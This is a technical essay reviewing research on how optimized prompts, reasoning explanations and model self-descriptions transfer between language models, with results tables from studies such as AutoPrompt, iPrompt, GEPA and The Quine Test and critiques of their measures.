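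PromptBridge adapts optimized prompts to a new model without a full search for every task. It first optimizes prompts for both the old and the new model on 54 programming tasks. GPT-5 then compares the pairs and summarizes how the new model's prompts differ from the old one's. For a new task, GPT-5 uses this summary to rewrite the old model's prompt. On HumanEval, the rewritten version of GPT-4o's prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 68.70% to 79.88%.

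The summary may have contributed little to that gain. When Wang and colleagues simply asked GPT-5 to improve the prompt for the named model, with no examples, Llama scored 78.66%. GPT-5 therefore produced about nine tenths of the improvement without information about how the two models' prompts differ. The summary mattered more for o3, which scored 92.27% with the unchanged prompt, 92.68% with GPT-5's simple revision and 97.15% with PromptBridge. On the harder CodeContests problems, the simple revision lowered o3's score from 48.61% to 31.88%, while PromptBridge raised it to 56.36%.

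A full search can also be cheap when a script checks the answers. The chess study's 141 optimization runs and its evaluations cost around $800, or less than $6 per run. However, such a search needs questions with known answers, and it can fail to find anything better, as it did for Luna. Given the DeepSeek result, it may be worth including other models' prompts among the candidates, since one of them may beat everything the optimizer finds and testing a few more adds little to the cost.

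Refitting a description to a new executor is less useful to an auditor because it produces a different text. If the new text scores higher, the auditor still can't tell whether the original description was wrong or just unsuited to the executor.

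## Searching for prompts with several models at once

The optimizers behind these transfer tables fitted each prompt to one model before anyone tried it on others. A search can also use two models, so that a prompt has to suit both. This might remove wording that works only because of one model's quirks and leave something closer to a statement of the task. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues tried such a search in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (2023). A year earlier, Singh and colleagues had compared readable and unreadable prompts on several models. Most of the models in both studies had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

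### AutoPrompt's search

AutoPrompt, an algorithm from 2020, builds prompts from tokens that need not form a sentence. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied it to slot filling, in which a model completes a fact. For example, given the subject Dante and the relation "place of birth", the model should answer Florence. A person would write "Dante was born in" and leave a blank. AutoPrompt uses up to 1,000 training facts for each relation to look for five tokens that make the right answers as probable as possible when placed between the subject and the blank.

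The search changes one position at a time. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model computes with. If a position holds token *v*, the estimated benefit of putting token *w* there instead is

$$\Delta(w) \approx (\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_v)\cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_v}\log P(y \mid x, \text{prompt})$$

where *x* is the subject, *y* the right answer and $\mathbf{e}$ an embedding. The gradient gives the direction in which to move the vector to make the right answer more probable, so a single calculation yields an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. AutoPrompt takes the tokens with the best estimates, measures their actual effect on a fresh batch of facts and keeps the winner. Nothing in this procedure rewards readability. For the relation "place of death", a search on BERT-base, an early Google model with 110 million parameters, produced a word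 fragment followed by "flees exilelessly downtown".

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested 15 models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters, on 41 relations. Accuracy averaged 32.6% when each model was prompted with token strings found by searching on that same model, compared with 22.0% for hand-written prompts such as "died in". But these strings often did worse on other models. BERT-base scored 50.1% with the strings found on it. With those same strings, BERT-large scored 47.0%, T5-large 32.3% and the smallest GPT-2 4.7%. T5-large scored 42.0% with strings found on T5-large itself.

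### Two models in one search

The remedy was to divide AutoPrompt's two steps between two models. A generator computes the gradients and proposes candidate tokens, and an evaluator scores the candidates and picks the best. The table gives the resulting prompts' average accuracy across all 15 models, along with two measures of how closely they resemble English. The last column compares each prompt with the hand-written prompt for the same relation and with those for other relations. A higher value means the prompt is more clearly about the right relation.

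| Generator | Evaluator | Average accuracy (%) | Real English words (%) | Similarity to the right hand-written prompt (*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 26.9 | 81.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 medium | 18.9 | 68.8 | 1.0 |
| T5-large | T5-large | 18.9 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| BERT-base | T5-large | 29.5 | 86.0 | 3.3 |
| BERT-base | GPT-2 medium | 27.0 | 88.6 | 3.5 |
| T5-large | GPT-2 medium | 16.0 | 73.3 | 1.4 |

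Adding T5-large to the search on BERT-base lowered accuracy on the three BERT models and raised it on the other twelve. Average accuracy on the 13 models that took no part in the search rose from 24.7% to 27.4%, so the gain doesn't come only from including T5-large in the average. T5-large scored 44.5% with the prompts found using both models, higher than with prompts found on T5-large alone. As with DeepSeek on the chess puzzles, a search on one model had missed prompts that worked better on that model.

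Mixing models didn't always help. Combining T5-large and GPT-2 medium did worse than using either model alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues think the generator affects the result more than the evaluator does, because the evaluator can only choose among the candidates the generator proposes.

All of these averages are low. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9%, the same as BERT-base's prompts and less than three points below the best mix. Some of the strings may work by making models more likely to give common answers. The word "downtown" just before the blank makes a city a likely answer, and a model with no information about the person might still give a large one. Comparing the models' wrong answers with the most common correct answers would test this guess.

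### What the more general prompts looked like

Rakotonirina and colleagues expected prompts that work on more models to contain more real words, depend less on word order and spread their information more evenly. They found all three differences when they compared prompts from the mix of BERT-base and T5-large with prompts from BERT-base alone.

The evidence for each is thin. The mix with GPT-2 medium had the highest share of real words but hardly transferred better than BERT-base alone. In the test of word order, shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy to 11.5% for both sets of prompts, from 50.1% for BERT-base's and 41.1% for the mixed ones. The mixed prompts kept a larger share of their accuracy (27.9% compared with 23.0%) only because they had started lower.

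The third difference, how evenly information is spread across the tokens, has a more plausible link to transfer. Deleting the last of the five tokens hurt BERT-base's prompts much more than the mixed ones, and a prompt that depends on one token will fail on any model that responds differently to that token. Alfageeh and colleagues cut everything from their prompts that one model could do without, and the shortened prompts often failed on other models. However, T5-large's own prompts transferred poorly even though they also withstood shuffling and deletion fairly well. The mixed prompts may have inherited this robustness from T5-large. Rakotonirina and colleagues don't claim that any of the three properties causes transfer.

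They had also expected the more general prompts to be closer in meaning to the hand-written ones, but the similarity measure fell from 5.3 to 3.3 when they added T5-large to the search. For "place of death", the mixed search produced "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in". These are all English words, but a reader would think the prompt was about an art teacher.

The hand-written prompts state their relations correctly, but the mixed prompts had higher average accuracy on all 15 models. Ranking prompts by their success across these models would have placed the prompt that mentions frescoes above "died in". The prompts that transferred better looked more like English but did not describe the relations any better.

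### iPrompt

Singh and colleagues designed iPrompt to search only among fluent texts, so it uses a language model to write the candidates. iPrompt first gives the model some examples of the task and has it propose several short instructions. It ranks these by how probable they make the right outputs and keeps the top few. It then cuts each one at a random point and has the model write new endings. For example, "Combine the numbers" might be cut to "Combine" and become "Combine both arguments". iPrompt repeats the cycle until the scores stop improving.

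The search used only GPT-J. For addition, iPrompt found "Create a function named 'sum'", while AutoPrompt found a string that includes "Returns Adding together". Singh and colleagues then tested both kinds of prompt on three other models, using ten arithmetic tasks and ten language tasks, such as naming a country's capital.

| Executor | Arithmetic, iPrompt (%) | Arithmetic, AutoPrompt (%) | Language, iPrompt (%) | Language, AutoPrompt (%) | Language, no prompt (%) |
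|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6.7B | 51.5 | 41.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| OPT 6.7B | 19.3 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT 20B | 54.4 | 23.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 62.1 | 40.8 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |

On arithmetic, iPrompt led AutoPrompt by 10 points on GPT-J but by 31 and 21 points on the two larger models. On the language tasks, GPT-3 scored five points lower with AutoPrompt's strings than with no prompt. Singh and colleagues suggest that iPrompt's descriptions generalize better because they are fluent.

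The gap widens only roughly with model size, since on arithmetic it is larger for GPT 20B than for GPT-3. The executors also differ in instruction tuning. The GPT-3 version tested was text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model that Honovich and colleagues call InstructGPT, which might be expected to work better with readable prompts. But GPT 20B had no instruction tuning, so this can't explain its gap.

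A more serious problem is that iPrompt's texts were also more accurate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fluency from that of content. On arithmetic, 60% of iPrompt's top prompts passed the keyword check for a correct description, compared with 13% of AutoPrompt's.

The search's success in recovering correct descriptions depended mainly on the model that ranked the candidates. Singh and colleagues measured recovery by mean reciprocal rank, the average across tasks of a score that is 1 if the top candidate is correct, 1/2 if the first correct candidate is second, and so on. Using a model with 1.3 billion parameters to write the candidates lowered this average from 0.418 to 0.399, but using it to rank them lowered it to 0.211. This is the reverse of AutoPrompt, where the generator mattered more. A small language model can write plausible instructions, but its performance when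 following them may not show which one is correct. It would therefore make sense to add several models to iPrompt's ranking step first.

### Clear instructions that GPT-J couldn't use

Singh and colleagues also used GPT-J to search for prompts that would make it classify film reviews and financial news as positive or negative. For comparison, they took human-written prompts from a public collection. The scores below are averages over four datasets.

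| Prompt | Run on GPT-J (%) | Run on GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 52.6 | 72.1 |
| iPrompt | 84.7 | 75.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 77.6 | 54.5 |
| None | 56.6 | 54.6 |

A typical human-written prompt was "What is the sentiment expressed in this text?" This is clear to a person, but on three of the four datasets GPT-J scored lower with such prompts than with no prompt. GPT-J scored 84.7% with iPrompt's prompts, so it could judge sentiment, and the problem was how it responded to the wording. Singh and colleagues suggest that models of this size may be brittle even among reasonable prompts. An evaluator who tested only on GPT-J would have rejected correct descriptions that work well on GPT-3.

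The comparison is a little unfair to the human prompts because they had to be adapted to a template that puts the prompt after the review, while iPrompt searched for prompts that suit this template. The mismatch may explain some of GPT-J's poor performance with the human prompts.

AutoPrompt's strings show the opposite failure. They were worth 21 points on GPT-J and nothing on GPT-3.

### Fluent text that describes nothing

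iPrompt's sentiment prompts transferred much better than AutoPrompt's, but many of them don't describe the task. One for film reviews reads "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my". Another, "To summarize this review!", did better on GPT-3 than every human-written prompt for the same reviews that used the same two answer words. Neither tells a reader to judge whether the review is positive.

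Fluency may help such prompts transfer between models regardless of their content. All of these models learned from text that people wrote, so each has learned how ordinary phrases are used. The effect of a string like "exilelessly" depends on how a particular model divides it into tokens and what that model has learned about those tokens.

Other experiments changed fluency more directly. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) added a penalty for high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, to an AutoPrompt-style search. The prompts became more fluent and more accurate. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), Wen, Jain and colleagues report that a similar constraint improves transfer between models. These experiments are better tests of fluency than the comparison of iPrompt with AutoPrompt, because the search is otherwise much the same. But better accuracy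 or transfer doesn't establish that the prompts described their tasks any better. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), a perplexity penalty brought in more common English words, but these were mostly about computer science and had little to do with the task.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, write the goal of a fluent search as a formula. To find a question *q* that leads a model to a given answer *a*, one minimizes

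$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

The first term is small when the question makes the answer likely, and the second is small when the question is fluent. When a common search method was used without the second term, many of the strings it found made the answer more probable than the real question did. The second term rules out most gibberish, but a fluent text that elicits the answer for some unrelated reason still scores well. Searching with several models would replace the first term with its average across those models. This would make accidental successes rarer, but the formula still wouldn't measure the text's meaning.

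Content clearly matters too, since the arithmetic instructions that differed in a single word were equally fluent, but only the correct ones worked on the larger models. For the sentiment prompts, a useful control would be to run GPT-3 on ordinary phrases about films, chosen without any scoring. If they did as well as iPrompt's, fluency and topic alone would explain the transfer. Fluency isn't necessary, though, since *RLPrompt* (2022) reports that gibberish prompts can also transfer.

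### Readable prompts and instruction-tuned models

In more recent experiments with instruction-tuned models, researchers have generally searched for prompts on one model and tested them on others, so the results don't show whether searching with several models at once would still help. These experiments have found that readable prompts can transfer very unevenly, as they did in the chess benchmark of Lesort and colleagues.

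Some prompts optimized on one model transfer well to another. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the optimizer of that name, reports that prompts optimized on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's aggregate score on six benchmarks by 9.0%. Three other optimizers, run directly on GPT-4.1 Mini, raised it by 3.3% to 6.1%.

Other prompts lose their advantage when a different model executes them. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt optimized on DeepSeek-V3.2 brought that model to 100% on a set of algebra problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with a hand-written prompt on both the algebra problems and a set of science questions, and GLM 5 also did so on the algebra. The percentages are consistent with tests of only 36 questions, so one answer may be worth almost three points. *APO-DD* (2026) found that, for separating interleaved conversations, some prompts that consistently helped Qwen3.5-9B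 left Gemma-4-12B below its starting score.

Prompts made for other models still transfer less well to weak executors. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts meant to make creative writing more varied and novel. On three models, prompts made for another model produced 84% to 112% of the gains from the model's own prompts. On the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they produced only 64% to 67% of the gain in variety and 79% to 83% of the gain in novelty.

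*PMPO* (2025) includes a small table showing how prompts transfer between models on a task that asks whether a series of directions leads back to the start. DeepSeek-1.5B scored 77.2% with its own prompt but 58.4%, not far above guessing, with one optimized on Qwen2.5-32B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.0% with the Qwen prompt and 80.0% with its own. Llama's scores contradict the paper's conclusion that prompts consistently work best on the model they were optimized on.

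These prompts are all readable, so fluency explains little about why some transfer and others don't. The early association between fluency and transfer came from comparing sentences with token strings, so it doesn't help in choosing between two sentences.

A mixed search would be easy to try with a current optimizer. GEPA could score every candidate on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a third model could then run the winning prompt. A fair comparison with a single-model search would give both searches the same total number of scored answers, because a search that used twice as many might find better prompts for that reason alone. Readers who hadn't seen the scores could then judge whether the winning prompts also described the task better.

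## Reasoning explanations passed from one model to another

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, collected human judgements alongside tests on several models. Each explanation they tested was a chain of thought (a reasoning model's written working) for a single answer, rather than a prompt for a whole task. In their view, part of what makes an explanation good is that it leads other models to the conclusion the explainer intended.

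### The experiment

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought in a marked-off space and then gives its answer. Pal and colleagues left that space empty or filled it with the model's own reasoning, another model's reasoning, or an ensemble explanation that several models had written together. They also tested each explanation after OpenAI's o4-mini had deleted the sentences that stated the answer.

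The five models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Pal and colleagues call them NRR, OpenT, OSS (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b), QwQ and DAPO. One test used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical quantity such as a risk score. The other used 100 samples from the instruction induction tasks of Honovich and colleagues, plus twelve new tasks such as finding the word with the most vowels and counting its consonants.

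Accuracy is the share of answers that match the answer key. Consistency is the share of pairs of models that give the same answer to a problem. For *K* models $e_i$, problems $x_n$ with explanations $z_n$, and right answers $y_n$,

$$A = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n}\sum_{i} m\big(e_i(z_n, x_n),\, y_n\big), \qquad C = \frac{2}{NK(K-1)}\sum_{n}\sum_{i<j} m\big(e_i(z_n, x_n),\, e_j(z_n, x_n)\big)$$

where *m* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The right answer appears only in the first formula, so consistency can rise without any gain in accuracy. Here is an invented example with two patients and four models.

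| Patient | Correct score | Answers with no explanation | Answers with a shared explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3, 3, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| B | 5 | 5, 5, 4, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |

The explanation for patient B counts one risk factor twice, and every model repeats the mistake. Accuracy is 50% in both columns, but consistency rises from 17% (one pair in six) to 100%.

### Readers that end up with the same score

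Transferred explanations substantially raised consistency on both datasets. The models weren't very consistent to begin with; even self-consistency on MedCalc-Bench ranged from only 20% to about 50%. The effect on accuracy depended on which model wrote the explanation. The table gives MedCalc-Bench accuracy in per cent, with stated answers left in the explanations.

| Explanation | NRR | OpenT | OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Average |
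|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | 29 |
| Each model's own | 13 | 24 | 43 | 41 | 41 | 32 |
| NRR's | 13 | 13 | 21 | 22 | 29 | 20 |
| OpenT's | 24 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
| OSS's | 39 | 40 | 43 | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| QwQ's | 41 | 40 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| DAPO's | 38 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 41 | 41 |

With no explanation, the five models' scores are up to 35 points apart. With QwQ's explanations, they are within a point of each other, which is unlikely if the models were still solving the problems independently. OpenT's explanations bring the scores almost as close together, but at about 25%. OSS, QwQ and DAPO all scored higher with no explanation than with OpenT's, so they were probably adopting its wrong answers.

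Accuracy on the instruction induction tasks is hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues measured it with BERTScore, and the average stayed between 0.55 and 0.61 no matter which explanation the model was given, or whether it was given one at all. BERTScore overrates empty phrases, so it may miss real differences here.

The MedCalc-Bench accuracies depend on an unreliable answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the notes, and finds that the original key makes leading models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they are. Some answers counted as wrong in the table may therefore be right. Pal and colleagues found the same trends in consistency when they repeated their analysis on a corrected version of the benchmark,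 but this does little to support the accuracy figures because consistency is measured without the answer key.

### Ensembles, reinforcement learning and human ratings

To build an ensemble explanation, the writing models each propose three continuations of at most 15 tokens. Another model picks the one that is least surprising under its own predictions. That text is added to the explanation, and the process repeats until the reasoning ends. The procedure does not check whether each sentence is true.

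These explanations often raised consistency above what a single writer achieved, but accuracy did not rise with it. The three ensembles averaged between 38% and 42% on MedCalc-Bench, about the same as OSS, QwQ or DAPO writing alone. Perhaps choosing the least surprising sentence filters out steps that only one model would take, which would help the readers agree without making them right more often.

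Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after its initial training, also made explanations transfer more consistently. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, consistency, accuracy with its own reasoning and average accuracy across models all rose from between 12% and 25% to between 44% and 46%. A DeepSeek model improved in consistency and in accuracy with its own reasoning, but average accuracy across models stayed flat, so, as in the invented example, models agreed more often but were not right more often.

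Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated explanations from OSS, DAPO and two ensembles. They rated how clear the steps were, how easy they were to follow, how much confidence they inspired and how good the explanation was overall. Pal and colleagues conclude that consistency predicts these preferences better than accuracy does.

I don't think this comparison tests accuracy fairly. The four sources' average accuracies lie within about three points of each other, so accuracy varied too little to predict much. Four sources are also very few for a correlation. Only one of the ensembles got the best ratings, although the project page credits ensembles in general with them. The ensemble in which QwQ and DAPO wrote and OSS chose scored 0.41 points higher for clarity than DAPO alone. The one in which QwQ and OSS wrote and DAPO chose scored 0.85 points lower. People evidently liked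 some of these explanations much more than others, but we can't tell from the study whether agreement among models was the reason.

### When the text contains the answer

An explanation that consists only of "The score is 7" would transfer perfectly between models, even though it explains nothing. Every model that can copy a number would give the same answer, and they would all be correct if 7 is right. A chain of thought usually states its answer before it ends, so copying could account for much of its success when it is passed to other models.

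In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided each chain of thought into ten parts and gave weaker models a growing portion of it. When these readers had the whole text, their average accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems came within 0.2 points of that of the models that wrote it, although the weakest reader solves only 15.6% of the problems on its own. When readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the text.

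When the readers could continue the reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before that point. A language model, with some human checking, classified the portions that had made the difference. About half supplied a general approach, such as a useful equation, and the rest supplied intermediate results. The same text can therefore supply an answer to copy or a start on the problem, depending on how the experiment lets the reader use it.

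Copying also affects how to interpret agreement among readers. Cheng and colleagues tried stopping as soon as four readers, answering without further reasoning, gave the same AIME answer. Accuracy was then 11.9 points below the writer's, because the readers had often agreed on a wrong answer. When the agreement also had to last for the next portion of text, accuracy was 1.5 points above the writer's. But in 92% of those cases the text had already stated the right answer, so stable agreement was a good sign mostly because the readers could copy it.

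This is why the answer-free condition matters in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. In that condition, o4-mini deleted the stated answers from the explanations. NRR, the smallest model, scored 10% with no explanation. Deleting the answers lowered its score from 41% to 34% with QwQ's explanations, from 38% to 31% with DAPO's, and from 39% to 26% with OSS's, so it kept more than half of its gain each time. The larger models' scores changed by at most six points, and sometimes rose. NRR apparently copied some answers that the larger models could work out from the remaining text.

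That remaining gain isn't necessarily due to better understanding, because an explanation can still reveal the answer after the sentences stating it are deleted. o4-mini is told to delete sentences that directly state the answer and keep every hint word for word. A sentence such as "Age adds one point, high blood pressure one and the earlier stroke two" would count as a hint. NRR could add those points to get four without knowing which risk factors belong in the score or finding them in the patient's notes.

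Cutting off the end of the text would be no safer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 36% to 49% of the chains of thought from its fine-tuned models mentioned the correct answer in the first fifth of the text. Some of these mentions may be coincidences, since a problem whose answer is 2 will often contain a 2 for other reasons.

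*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* uses a stricter test, in which a reader sees the explanation without the problem. If the reader can still predict the answer, the explanation leaks, even if no sentence states the answer. A leaking explanation can still be good. The method compares the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averages the two differences with equal weight. Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. At 97%, only 30 explanations in 1,000 don't leak, but they determine half of the final score.

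*RORA* (2024) is a later method for scoring explanations even when they leak the answer, and its scores align more closely with human evaluation. It measures how informative an explanation is, but doesn't directly check whether the explanation is true.

Leaked answers don't explain all the differences between the models that write the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long portions of 84,000 chains of thought by twelve reasoning models. They ranked the reasoning models by how often the small models answered correctly. The ranking was similar when they used only the portions that came before any mention of the right answer, with an average correlation of 0.84.

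The most accurate writer in that study, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of twelve in how much its explanations helped the small models. In the MedCalc-Bench table, by contrast, the three larger models wrote the most helpful explanations. The choice of problems seems to explain the difference. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all twelve writers had solved, so no writer could lose points for leading readers to a wrong answer. The remaining differences come from how much of the working each writer spells out, and a strong model may skip steps that a weak reader needs. Accuracy and helpfulness were only weakly correlated in any case (−0.39), and Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the most accurate writers, was also the most helpful.

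### From one patient to many

An explanation of one patient's risk score may implicitly contain the score even after careful editing, because a complete derivation determines its conclusion. A description of how to calculate the score for any patient doesn't have this problem. In a forum comment on a proposal to test models' explanations, Ryd notes that rules written for many questions can't reveal the answer to a specific one.

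In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) added the specification of the relevant clinical calculator to each MedCalc-Bench prompt, including its formula, the meaning of its inputs and its scoring rules. The 55 specifications covered 1,100 patient cases, an average of 20 each. GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding step-by-step instructions for working through the problem raised it by only another half a percentage point.

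The gain is much larger than any average gain in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, but the two aren't directly comparable because Krohn-Grimberghe used other models, corrected parts of the answer key and gave the models access to Python. Some of the larger gain may also come from specifying which version of a formula the answer key uses. That detail still describes the task and doesn't give the answer for a particular patient.

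Task descriptions can leak answers in other ways. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3's winning instructions contained worked examples, and a model can copy the answer if a test input matches one of them. A description could also push the model towards the most common answer, as some of AutoPrompt's strings may have done. Keeping test inputs out of the description solves the first problem, and a test set with equal numbers of each answer helps with the second.

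One could test directly whether an explanation contains a reusable method by giving another model QwQ's explanation for one patient as a worked example, then asking it to calculate the same risk score for a second patient whose result is different. A model that merely copies the first answer will be wrong. If accuracy still improves, the explanation must have supplied something that applies beyond the first patient, although that might be only the format of the answer.

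A misleading task description may do less damage than a misleading explanation. Pal and colleagues put the explanation where the model would normally reason, so the model had little chance to reconsider it. An executor that receives a task description can still reason before it answers, and may correct a mistake, as InstructGPT did with "life" and "lives". Executors that repair a faulty description in different ways will also agree less often than models that all copy the same faulty conclusion.

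The distinction between accuracy and consistency also applies to task descriptions. "Reverse the word" is clear, but it would lead most capable executors to the same wrong answer in the antonym task. "Sort the list" might describe its task correctly and still produce disagreement. High consistency on many inputs is therefore better evidence that a description is clear than that it is correct. A biologist with a new dataset could use consistency to find vague descriptions even without an answer key. The executors should also run the same inputs with no description, because models with similar priors may agree even without one.

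## Self-descriptions tested on other models

Simulatability applies equally to descriptions that models write about themselves. *The Quine Test*, which found no benefit from authorship when models described recorded choices, also gave models' free self-descriptions to other models to test whether one model's text about itself is complete enough to make another choose as the first does. The title refers to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code.

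### Ten models and 110 questions

Ten models from nine developers answered 110 questions, each a choice between two short options. One question is whether the model prefers "A memorable rounded figure for the headline" or "The exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". Others are about foreign aid, AI governance, culture or the model itself. Each model answered every question several times, with the options in both orders.

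The researchers then measured fidelity, which is how closely a reader's choices match the author's. If the author picks the first option of question *i* with probability $p_i$ and the reader does so with probability $q_i$, the fidelity over *N* questions is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i, q_i)$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 when both models pick each option equally often and 1 when they always pick opposite options. If one model always picks the first option and the other splits evenly, it is about 0.31. A model compared with a second run of itself scored 0.979 on average, and two different models scored about 0.89.

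Each author wrote descriptions of itself in roughly 100, 500 and 2,000 words. Some writing prompts stated that the text would control another system. Others mentioned no purpose, and the self-descriptions in this table come from those. The readers then answered the 110 questions with a description as their system prompt.

| Text given to the reader | Fidelity to the author without the text | Fidelity with the text | Change |
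|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description, 100 words | 0.892 | 0.878 | −0.014 |
| Self-description, 500 words | 0.892 | 0.875 | −0.018 |
| Self-description, 2,000 words | 0.892 | 0.880 | −0.013 |
| Unrelated prose, 500 words | 0.892 | 0.883 | −0.010 |
| The author's answers to all 110 questions | 0.863 | 0.960 | +0.097 |

(The last row covers three of the ten models. Some changes differ from the subtraction by 0.001 because of rounding.)

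Explaining the purpose to the model writing the description made no difference. Rewording the description didn't help either, nor did telling the model reading it to answer exactly as the described entity would. In every condition that used a self-description as the system prompt, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average gain was below +0.01, about a tenth of the gain from the list of answers. The bound was calculated by resampling the questions, so it applies only to these models and texts. Individual pairs varied around the average. Grok 4.3's 500-word description brought DeepSeek-V3 closer to Grok by 0.065, while ten of the 20 pairs moved significantly further apart.

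The list of answers is a positive control. Its success shows that a system prompt can change these choices and that the fidelity measure can detect the change. It doesn't show that a description could work, because the list, like a chain of thought that states its conclusion, gives the model reading it something to copy.

An optimizer did not improve on the descriptions that the author models wrote. For each pair of author and reader models, it received the author's choices that the reader had failed to match on a separate set of questions, and it rewrote the description five times. In five of the six pairs, no rewrite beat the original. In the sixth, the best rewrite scored 0.006 higher than the original on the questions used for selection but 0.169 lower on the 110 test questions.

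### The similarity that was already there

With its own 500-word description as the system prompt, a fresh copy of the model that wrote it scored 0.918 on average, compared with 0.875 for other models. The copy scored 0.979 without any description, so the text made it less like the author. Someone who tested descriptions only on their authors might therefore mistake the 0.918 for evidence that the text had captured most of the author's preferences.

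An invented example shows why the comparison has to be made separately for each reader.

| Reader | Fidelity without the description | Fidelity with the description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the author | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Model P | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Model Q | 0.76 | 0.86 | +0.10 |

The description helped Q most, although Q scores lowest with it. Subtracting the average starting value of 0.88 from every score wouldn't correct this, because it would show a gain of 0.05 for the author's copy, which actually got worse, and a loss of 0.02 for Q, which actually improved. The own-model advantage in prompt search benefits the user even if the text contributes nothing to it, but here it would be mistaken for information in the description.

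Readers also differ in how much they can improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If a reader predicts a model's answers with accuracy $a_0$ before seeing an explanation and $a_1$ afterwards, the normalized gain is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

In the invented table, Q achieves 42% of the possible improvement in fidelity and P achieves 10%. The ratio for the author's copy is −250%, because a small loss is divided by a gap of only 0.02. The ratio is therefore unreliable for readers whose fidelity starts near the maximum.

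Subtracting the accuracy of readers that haven't seen a description can make a true description score poorly. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to follow its own stated rules raised the accuracy with which readers predicted its behaviour without seeing the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the rules to add. A perfectly true description of a very ordinary model would add almost nothing, since readers would have guessed the model's behaviour anyway.

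One alternative is to prevent readers from using what they already know. Automated simulatability tests sometimes do this by replacing the names of a classifier's categories with labels such as "Class_1", so that a reader can't classify the text independently. But Poché and colleagues found that an "explanation" revealing only which category each label stood for outscored every real explanation method they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

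### Readers moved, but mostly not towards the author

In *The Quine Test*, reading a 500-word self-description written by another model changed a model's probability of choosing an option by 0.119 per question on average, compared with 0.094 for unrelated prose and 0.044 between two runs with the same generic prompt. But most of the change had little to do with the model that wrote the description. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the reader model ended up further from the author model by a standard measure of distance.

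The researchers also checked whether a reader's choices moved further towards the model that had written the description than towards a third model. They did in 46 of 96 cases, when chance would give 48. Descriptions written by different models tended to shift the same reader's choices in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.53. Each reader seems to respond to this kind of text in its own way, whichever model the text describes.

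### Whether a model can predict itself better

A self-description might fail because the model that wrote it has no more information about its own behaviour than an outsider does. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this without passing a description between models. In its flip-rate task, a model is given a prompt and an edited version, and estimates how likely the edit is to change the answer. The researchers find the true rate by sampling answers to both prompts.

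The reported measure is skill, the score minus that of a dummy predictor that ignores the individual example. Subtracting the dummy's score matters because if a model's answers change only 5% of the time, a predictor can be right in 95% of cases by always predicting no change.

After training on the task, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each predicted their own behaviour and the other's, with results averaged over 20 random seeds. The models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself. The study shows the sizes of these differences only in a bar chart, but it gives figures for a second pair of models, where there was an advantage.

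| Predicting model | Skill on Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Skill on GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

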